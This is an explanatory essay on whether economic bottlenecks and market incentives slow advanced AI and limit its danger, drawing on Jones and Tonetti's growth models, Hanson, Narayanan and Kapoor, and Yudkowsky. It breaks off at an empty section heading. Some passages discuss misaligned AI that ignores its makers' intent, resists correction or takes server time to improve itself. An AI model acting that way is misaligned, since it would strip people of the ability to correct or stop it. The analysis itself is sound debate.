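# Do economic bottlenecks and market incentives limit the pace and danger of advanced AI?

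## The claim, its opponents and the economics behind it

The dispute over economic bottlenecks and AI is about how quickly advanced AI would change the world, and whether the forces that slow it down would also make it safer. Advanced AI here means machines that can do most mental work and, with the help of robots, much manual work. Some economists and a few computer scientists expect such machines to transform the economy over decades and to do less harm than many AI researchers fear. They argue from ordinary economics that production needs many inputs at once and that firms make money by selling things customers can rely on. People who work on the risks of AI reply that machines may learn to supply the missing inputs, that AI research may speed up long before the rest of the economy does, and that no firm would bear the full cost of a disaster.

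The answer matters for policy. The economics blog Noahpinion reports that almost every AI safety discussion its author hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and whether governments and developers should deliberately slow it down.

### Three separate claims

The economists' position contains three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

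The claim about growth is that tasks nobody has automated limit the output of the whole economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. That decision is a weak link, an essential task whose low output limits total output however well the other tasks are done. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay explains in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that, on this view, the question is what other than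 AI will limit the speed of growth. AI will not create more land or natural resources, and organisations and politics have to change too. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Many of the more alarming forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. If this process kept accelerating without matching growth in other inputs, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that the other inputs are scarce. The writer Ramez Naam, whose case Noahpinion summarises, argues that diminishing returns will make each further speed-up in AI research demand exponentially more money and research compute, the computing power a developer uses for experiments and training. The Princeton computer scientist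 Arvind Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that experience is scarce too. He says AI developers have used up what the internet can teach, so their systems must now learn by doing, and they can do that only as fast as people adopt them, which is why self-driving cars took decades.

The third claim, the only one about danger, is that markets reward AI that people can control, so the pursuit of profit limits the danger. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted at length in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with law and competition pushing each towards the "civil, lawful" behaviour that customers want. He also expects the best systems to have rivals of similar ability, so that none can dictate terms. In a podcast interview excerpted in *AI normal technology* (2025), Narayanan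 compares AI with cars. For decades the public held drivers, not manufacturers, responsible for safety. Once that changed, selling a car with very poor safety engineering no longer made business sense. The incentive in his example therefore depended on society first deciding who was responsible.

Hanson grants that competition sometimes leads firms to "hurt us all a little via things like pollution", though he thinks such cases are rare. Economists call this an external cost, meaning harm a firm causes to others but doesn't pay for. A factory that pollutes a river pays for its coal and workers but not for the dead fish, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for everything. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and his critics is over whether the loss of control over AI is a rare exception of this kind or the main case.

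### The argument from loss of control

The opposing argument has only a few steps, starting with the assumption that developers will build systems more capable than people at planning, persuasion, programming and the other skills that power depends on.

Such systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Training rewards a system for what it does, and more than one underlying goal can produce good behaviour in training. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten paraphrases the defence of this step by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of this view. Evolution shaped human beings to leave as many surviving children as possible, and people know this, but hardly anyone organises a life around it. In the same way, a capable AI could know exactly what its makers wanted and not care. The analogy shows that a system can know what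 it was shaped to do without wanting to do it, but not how often this would happen in systems that engineers, unlike evolution, train, test and retrain on purpose.

Developers may then deploy the systems anyway. The developer gets the profits and the lead over rivals, while most of any harm would fall on others as an external cost, and a firm can lose no more than it is worth. Holding back also looks futile when others will not. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote, in a passage that Noahpinion reprints, that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation is so compelling that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." Even a developer that is not reckless will make the same decision if it believes that the risk is small and that the next firm would be less careful.

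The last step is that people may not be able to regain control of AI once they lose it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that matter to their future. Markets correct bad products after they fail. When a car crashes, customers leave, the insurer raises the premium and the next model is better. An AI system that has both reason and ability to resist correction might stop this process at the first failure.

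None of these steps requires a sudden leap, but the best-known version of the argument includes one, and Hanson has mostly criticized that leap. In Overcoming Bias' *AI risk again*, he lists what it would take for one small venture to outgrow the rest of the world: it must stumble on a single extremely potent innovation, keep rivals from using it, solve the huge internal coordination problems of its new system, and find that it has built an agent with its own plans when it meant to build a tool. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, puts the chance of such a scenario at well under one percent, partly because owners who test and monitor a very profitable system would probably notice its values changing. That estimate covers all of these assumptions together, so it doesn't apply to a slower loss of control, spread over many firms, in which no single project pulls ahead.

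### Who holds what

Hanson comes closest to holding the whole optimistic position. His doubts about AI research rest more on the history of innovation than on any particular scarce input. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that progress can be lumpy within a narrow field, but the lumps add up to smooth change across a field as broad as "mental tasks".

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept the claims about growth and research but argue for safety on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, expect its transformative effects to take decades, and describe it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. In their newsletter of the same name, they say they do not expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence,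 because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and better technical design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Their case for safety is mainly that people can control AI without first aligning it. It relies little on faith in markets, and one of Narayanan's World Bank slides advises worrying about "unchecked capitalism" instead of superintelligence.

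Among the opponents, Yudkowsky argues most forcefully from misalignment. He and Hanson have disagreed since at least 2008, when they debated sudden AI takeoff at length on Hanson's blog. *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis* describes itself as a sequel to that debate. Tom Davidson disagrees with the economists mainly about speed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, name him among the researchers who think explosive growth is possible once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Ajeya Cotra has worked on both halves of the opposing case, the speed of AI progress and the danger of misaligned systems, and she debated Narayanan in *Asterisk* on whether AI progress has a speed limit.

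Jones fits neither camp. He is a leading proponent of the view that the economic gains from AI may come slowly, but he also takes the danger seriously. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, he considers under what conditions society should continue developing AI at all, given that many experts fear a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction. In a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) cited his own paper on how much to spend on reducing that risk. In his 2026 essay, he warns that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring its harms sooner. A chain breaks when one link breaks, so a bad actor with an AI that excels only at software could do great damage by hacking a virology lab or the financial system.

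### Complements, substitutes and σ

The claims about growth and about research both depend on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input rises by 1 percent relative to another, a cost-minimising firm uses σ percent less of it relative to the other. Inputs with σ below one are complements, like ambulances and ambulance drivers, and a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the other is. Inputs with σ above one are substitutes, like road and rail freight, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other.

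The standard way to turn σ into a prediction about output is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, "constant" because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. For two tasks with outputs A and B and equal weights, total output Y is

Y = (½ A^r + ½ B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The formula raises the output of each task to the power r, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/r. With more tasks, the average includes all of them, each with its own weight. When σ is exactly one, r is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches one the result approaches the geometric mean, here the square root of AB.

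Suppose an office produces reports by drafting and checking, with a fixed staff for each. A, B and Y all start at 1. AI then makes drafting a hundred times more productive and leaves checking unchanged.

| σ | Output after drafting improves 100-fold | Output if drafting improves without limit | Effect of a further 1% gain in drafting, starting from 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.01% |
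| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling | 0.5% |
| 2 | 30.25 | no ceiling | 0.91% |

The same hundredfold improvement can multiply output by about 30 or by just under 2, depending on σ. If σ is 2, r is ½ and output is (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)² = 5.5² ≈ 30. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 / (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1) = 1 / 0.505 ≈ 1.98.

That last sum also shows why output can never more than double when σ is 0.5. Drafting contributed 0.5 to the denominator before the improvement and contributes 0.005 after it. Further progress can push that 0.005 towards zero, but checking still contributes 0.5, and 1 divided by 0.5 is 2. The same arithmetic applies to a journey with two legs of equal length that take the same time. Even if a traveller could cover the first leg instantly, the trip would still take half as long as before, so the average speed would only double.

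The example assumes that the drafters do not switch to checking. If they were half the staff and could all switch, there would still be a ceiling, but it would be four instead of two. More importantly, the row for 0.9 shows that although any σ below one implies a limit, a value close to one makes the limit so high that it hardly constrains anything. The economists' argument therefore requires σ to be well below one.

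Tasks can also be complements when machines replace people within each task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labour are perfect substitutes within a task, while the tasks themselves are complements. AI can therefore take over drafting completely and output will still be limited by how fast the checkers work. The argument about AI research uses the same function with other inputs, usually research effort and research compute. If σ between those two is low, a fixed stock of chips limits what a million automated researchers can produce, just as checking limits the office after a hundredfold increase in drafting.

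### From slow growth to safety

The production function has no term for danger. Y measures goods and services, and a low σ limits how much an improved AI can add to them, but not how much a misaligned system could destroy. Developers could lose control of an important system while the economy grows at 2 percent a year, or keep every system firmly under control while it grows at 20 percent. The economists need a further premise to show that slow growth implies safety.

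According to a Princeton summary (2026) of a seminar by Jones and Tonetti, weak links may delay explosive growth by 75 years, and humanity "may have time" to deal with AI's existential risks along with inequality and politics. The second claim follows from the first only if dangerous capabilities arrive as late as the growth does and people use the delay well.

Another possible argument is that harm, like profit, depends on slow changes such as new products, retrained staff and changed laws. Narayanan and Kapoor, who did much to popularise the point about slow economic change, do not think this applies to deliberate misuse. They observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They base their case about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders,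 and they write in their newsletter that it is coherent to accept their views on the economy and reject their views on safety.

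## How tasks left to humans limit economic growth

A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why this makes concerts more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Factory workers produce far more per hour than their grandparents did, so factories can afford to pay them more, and orchestras must raise pay too or lose their musicians. If people keep going to concerts despite the higher prices, concerts take a growing share of spending. The Baumol effect is this shift in spending toward goods and services whose productivity is hard to raise.

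The drift slows growth because an economy grows at roughly the average rate of its parts, weighted by what people spend on each. Suppose productivity rises by 10 percent a year in manufacturing and not at all in services. While each accounts for half of all spending, overall productivity rises by 5 percent a year. Once manufactured goods become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, overall productivity rises by 1 percent a year, even though manufacturing productivity still rises by 10 percent. Manufacturing's share of spending shrinks this way only if the two are complements. If σ were above one, people would buy so much more of the cheaper goods that manufacturing's share would grow.

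Jones and Tonetti point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers is lower than in 2000, even though computing power has grown. The share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3 percent. Computer prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with σ below one. The earlier rise is also consistent with σ below one if firms were then finding new uses for computers faster than the old uses became cheaper.

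### Automating most tasks and automating all of them

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. They treated production as a set of tasks, and automation as the movement of tasks from people to machines. Each time a task moves, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, while the machines are spread over more. In their model, bottlenecks can hold growth down as long as people still do some tasks, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarises the bounded case as growth limited by the sectors that are hard to improve.

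A formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper shows how far apart "most" and "all" are. Take the production function from the previous section and let machines do some of the tasks without any limit on quantity. When σ is below one, they drop out of the average, as drafting did in the office example. If they accounted for a share s of spending beforehand, the remaining tasks contribute 1 − s, and total output rises by a factor of

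(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Everything | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The one-third figure for cognitive work is a guess. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for work a person could do remotely at a computer. Even infinite productivity in all such work would raise output by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3.

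The last two rows differ in kind. Perfectly automating 95 percent of tasks makes people richer once, but growth then falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent, which may be very low. If nothing remains for people to do, output depends only on machines, which can build more machines.

The middle rows also depend heavily on σ, and Jones and Tonetti have changed the value they use. In their slides of 9 January, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they used 0.5 and reported that automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by 50 percent. In March they used 0.3. By August, Conversable Economist had reported a gain of 19 percent from replacing half of all economic inputs, rather than a third. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. With the same σ, replacing the original third would give a gain of only 11 percent.

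The calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle, because it holds output on every other task fixed. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, the gain would then be about 48 percent instead of 19. That is still modest for automating all desk work, but the 19 percent figure measures only the effect before anyone has adjusted.

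### How machines produced past growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, criticized people who predict bottlenecks for seldom saying how much those bottlenecks will limit growth. Jones and Tonetti's paper is the most thorough attempt so far to quantify this. Unless a later source is named, the figures below come from Version 0.4 of their paper, which is dated 29 March 2026 and marked preliminary.

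The model has a fixed list of tasks, and for each task a firm compares the cost of labour with the cost of capital. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten forms, at $3 a form, while a machine costs $40 an hour and processes twelve, at $3.33 a form. The firm keeps the clerk. If the machine improves to fourteen forms an hour, its cost falls to $2.86 a form and the firm switches. A rise in wages could also make the firm switch, even if the machine did not improve.

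If machines improve smoothly, a firm automates a task when using a machine costs the same as using a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as productivity in the task grows faster than it did before. Machines improve every year, while a clerk today processes forms by hand at much the same speed as a clerk in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti turn this into an equation for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more equipment do not explain:

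productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline combines human improvement with progress from other sources that raises output on all tasks equally. In the American private business sector, productivity has grown 1.2 percent a year since 1950. Over that period, the baseline was −0.1 percent a year, the capital share was 0.35, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. On this accounting, nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people.

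However, as machines get better at the tasks they already do, those tasks become cheap and capital's share of income shrinks, just as the share of factory goods does in Baumol's account. The gain from better machines would fade if firms did not keep giving them new tasks.

To find out how much that mattered, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks firms had automated and when, but no statistical office collects this data. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches sources and writes reports. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, including only tasks that existed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how much of each task was automated in each decade, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". In the private business sector, the average automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means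 that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

They also had to assume something about which tasks would be automated next, and chose to assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

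In a simulation that froze the list of automated tasks in 1950, machines kept improving at their actual rate, but firms could not assign them new tasks. Capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and at least 87 percent of productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 disappeared. Freezing the list in 1987 removed about half of later productivity growth in retail and software, and a fifth in computer manufacturing.

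The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its inputs. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The estimates from Deep Research matter even more. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the equation no longer implies that machines accounted for most of the productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which will reveal random error but not a mistake that the tool makes every time.

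The value of σ has better support. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey that puts the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole at 0.3, and individual studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because the broader figure also reflects firms' freedom to move tasks from people to machines. But all these estimates describe a past economy in which machines could do only particular jobs.

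### Two simulations of the future

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that research improves machines. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines better at every task, though much better at some than at others. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research. Following earlier studies, they also assume that ideas get harder to find, which slows this feedback loop. With the values they chose, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate.

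Whether the flywheel wins depends on a number they call Φ. It is approximately

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth of total output.

If Φ is below one, growth rises for a while and then settles at a steady rate. If it is above one, growth keeps accelerating, and on paper income becomes infinite at a definite date. (No real economy would reach infinity, of course; the date marks when the model stops being usable.)

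One simulation extends the historical trends of the private business sector. It assumes that human improvement is 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, and total output initially grows by 3 percent a year, with population growth contributing 1 percentage point. These values put Φ close to one, at 0.95 in the full calculation. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed constant.

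In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast, relative to people, as they have in the computer industry. The gap between machine and human improvement is 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6, and Φ is about 2. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks. Even in this case, the last weak links delay the explosion for about 40 years. The simulation starts with growth at 4.2 percent a year, about double the US average since 1870, so if this break from the trend had begun, it would already show in the statistics.

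Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with three endings: machines eventually do every task, a few percent of tasks always remain human, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the simulation based on private business, the three are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth statistics from that period would be almost no help in predicting whether full automation was coming. After that, growth explodes in one economy and falls towards half a percent a year in another.

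The estimates have changed from version to version. Jones and Tonetti wrote in Version 0.3, from January, that output in 2060 would be 19 percent above trend. Their slides from that month used σ = 0.5 and Φ = 1.40, so even the historical path led to infinite income after 178 years. In March, with σ = 0.3, the same path led to no explosion unless machines eventually took over every task. The 75-year delay in the February summary of the Princeton seminar comes from the earlier figures. In the latest figures, from Jones's slides of 1 May 2026, output in 2060 is 15 percent above trend if history continues, and growth in 2040 is 13 percent a year if the whole economy behaves like computers.

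The slow start has stayed the same through these revisions. If past trends continue, the economy looks much like the present one for the next two or three decades. But a modest change in σ can decide whether growth explodes later, because Φ is so close to one.

### Whether the past is a guide to AI

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts the historical half of the paper and writes that it will surely become a standard reference on past automation. But he says that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist could have assembled the parts ten years ago. He then lists what he thinks is missing.

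The most persuasive criticism of the model concerns directed innovation. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task, and the hardest tasks are automated last. In a real economy, innovators have a reason to target the task that limits output, because whoever automates it makes a fortune. Jones says in his own slides that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. Coey also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, in which an advance in AI counts the same as an advance in packaging, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research. He doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay constant once AI helps scientists search earlier work and choose experiments.

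Another of his suggestions is to add digital workers as a third input alongside labour and capital, with a stock that grows through its own investment. This would ease the model's main constraint on growth, the slow growth and improvement of the human workforce. But Jones and Tonetti already allow capital to replace people completely at any task where it is cheaper, and a program that does a programmer's job is capital in that sense. A separate stock would change the result only if digital workers multiplied faster than other machines or were good at tasks that other machines cannot do, and a digital worker without a body cannot do a task like rewiring a house.

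The blog Bayesian Investor addresses that point. Its author heard Jones speak and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes almost all of the disagreement to the arrival of robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person, which he expects around 2030. In the historical data, tasks are automated a few at a time and many hard ones remain, because engineers had to design a different machine for each. A robot that can learn any job would take over the remaining tasks all at once. After that, σ would no longer tie growth to human labour, though other limits, such as energy, would remain.

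His evidence is weakest on timing. He relies on tests of cognitive skill, including the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and asserts that the pattern carries over to physical work. He also cites two robotics papers as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. None of this shows that a robot can do a plumber's job at a plumber's price, and in Jones and Tonetti's model price determines whether machines take over a task.

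Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's better objection is that these tasks may well resist automation, but nobody needs them to build more factories. The model leaves this out because it has a single kind of output, which people either consume or turn into machines and research. In the model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore slows robot production as much as a shortage of electricians does. If the industries that make chips, robots and power plants could run without people, they could grow very quickly while care and teaching stayed as they are. Measured GDP would then be misleading, because the Baumol effect would shift spending towards care and teaching and away from the fastest-growing industries.

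Defenders of the weak-link view reply that they do not merely extend past trends. The computer-industry simulation assumes that automation moves much faster than it has historically, and growth still takes decades to explode. Jones's favourite precedent is the self-driving car. Vehicles completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. The last few percent of the task took longer than everything before it. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet were also general-purpose technologies, and none of them visibly moved American growth away from 2 percent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth does eventually explode, as their critics predict, once the last weak links are gone.

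This answers the objection about the speed of automation better than the one about the shape of the automation curve. The faster simulation still uses a curve, fitted to data from 1950 to 2023, for how much harder each successive task is to automate than the one before. Machines move along the curve faster, but it still ends in a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. If general-purpose robots made those tasks much easier to automate, the simulation would need a different curve, and no data yet exist to fit one. Coey concedes that the critics lack a model of their own when he repeats the economists' saying that it "takes a model to beat a model". One candidate has since appeared. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Davidson and colleagues built a model this year in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The two sides can therefore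 agree on most of the mathematics and still disagree about how quickly machines will learn to do the last jobs.

### What has happened inside firms

The simulations assume that a firm switches to the machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. Real firms take longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change on this delay. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from adoption, when organisations change how they work. AI models can improve every few months, but adoption is limited by the pace of hiring, training, procurement and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

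Factory electrification is the usual precedent for slow gains from a new technology. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor and changing nothing else. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which often required a new building. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) notes that the transition was not complete until the 1940s, and quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called it "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". AI needs no new buildings for most office work, so the comparison may overstate the delay there, but offices would still need to reorganise.

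In the latest US Census Bureau figures, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 percent to 22 percent over eight months on the same survey question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed the survey in August 2026. That growth is quick for a business technology, but almost four in five firms still don't use AI. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for a single purpose the same as one that has rebuilt itself around AI, so the share is a poor measure of how much work has moved to machines.

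Firms may also stop short of full automation because it isn't profitable. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 a year on people who process claims and can buy systems that do different shares of the work.

| Share of claims the system handles | Cost of system | Cost of people for the rest | Total | Total if systems cost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
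| 80% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| 95% | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $60,000 |

These invented numbers follow a common pattern in which the most unusual claims cost the most to automate. The insurer first buys the system that handles 80 percent of claims. When prices halve, it buys the one that handles 95 percent and keeps a few people for the rest, even though a machine could handle every claim. Full automation would become the cheapest choice only when system prices fell to about one eighteenth of their original level. Until then, people still do part of the work, and that part can become a weak link if the number of claims grows.

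The price of the AI itself has fallen much further than that. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*, reprints the abstract of a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, who found that the price of using language models had dropped roughly a thousandfold. If the model were the main expense, firms would have automated the last 5 percent long ago. Fitting the system into the firm's other software, checking its work and dealing with its mistakes are still expensive. Those costs fall only if AI learns to do that work too, which is what the critics predict about weak links, at the scale of a single firm.

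Economists using similar methods disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity over the coming decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points, which would increase the growth rate of American business productivity by more than half.

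Software is the best place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. One team reported in July 2026 that code submissions had doubled, but people still have to review that code, fit it into a product and decide whether the product is ready. According to MIT Sloan's account in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

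The gap between the 180% rise in coding and the 30% rise in releases does not determine σ on its own, because the estimate depends on the weight coding has in the production function from the previous section. If coding and everything else that goes into a release have equal weight, the two increases imply a σ of 0.3, the value in Jones and Tonetti's March version. But a σ of about one fits just as well if coding is only a quarter of the job, and at that value there is no ceiling. The gap is strong evidence that making software always involved more than coding. Showing that the other tasks will keep holding releases back would require following the same teams for several years to see whether releases catch up as AI takes over testing and review too. The flat downloads suggest a limit that better tools for programmers would not remove, since users have only so much time for new software.

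## Whether automated researchers can do without more computing power

The growth models in the previous section treat AI research as a small part of the economy, so AI developers could speed up their own research tenfold with little effect on the growth statistics. But the resulting better systems could then work on the tasks that hold back the rest of the economy. The slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) open with a passage that makes this argument. Its writer grants that robotics may take longer and that regulation may slow AI's spread in medicine and law, but expects automated AI engineers to solve the remaining problems.

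The loop also needs only a narrow set of skills. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the skills that help improve algorithms from the broader skills that raise output elsewhere. A system that excels at programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, could speed up AI research while remaining bad at legal work and hospital care. Even if Jones and Tonetti's GDP forecast held for decades, we could therefore infer little from it about how fast AI was improving. That depends on whether AI research has a weak link of its own. The obvious candidate is research compute, because AI developers find out what works mostly by running experiments.

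### The 2008 debate and the chain reaction

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about self-improvement, long before anyone could measure it. Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He granted that a group of tools sometimes improves quickly in this way, but argued that such bursts usually run out and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

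Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

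Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his group's output fed back into its own work too slowly, which Yudkowsky called a lack of recursion. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat more productive but no smarter, whereas an AI that improves AI is improving the researcher. This makes Engelbart a weaker precedent than Hanson supposed. But Hanson's point about small insights still holds if finding each one takes an experiment that even a better researcher cannot skip.

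Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to frame the dispute as a question about a number like k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. When Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. With k below one, each rise would have levelled off. Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent number is for an AI that uses its thinking to improve its thinking. If it is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, AI adds to growth gradually, a view he attributed to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed this. If it is far above one, a system could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on more servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

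He leaned towards high returns, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. He called that comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and left the size of the returns as an open problem. The economists who have since worked on the problem use a different equation but look for the same kind of threshold.

### When better algorithms speed up their own improvement

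Let A stand for the quality of AI algorithms, measured by how little computation they need to reach a given level of performance. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much. In a standard model of research, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995,

growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research effort, and λ (lambda) measures how much adding effort helps. λ is usually below one because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

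While people do the research, R grows only as fast as firms hire. If hiring stopped, every advance in A would slow the next one. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7 percent. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take seven and a half years with λ at 0.6. Progress is then twice as fast as at the start, and in the model A becomes infinite shortly before year fifteen. With λ at 0.4, ten doublings take about fourteen years, and progress is then half as fast as at the start. The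 two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first two or three doublings.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio of λ to β exceeds one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from historical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their range of 1 to 4 beside other published estimates, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the central values are above one, but several of the error ranges extend below it. All the estimates cover a period when people did the research and had more compute each year.

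### Compute as a second input

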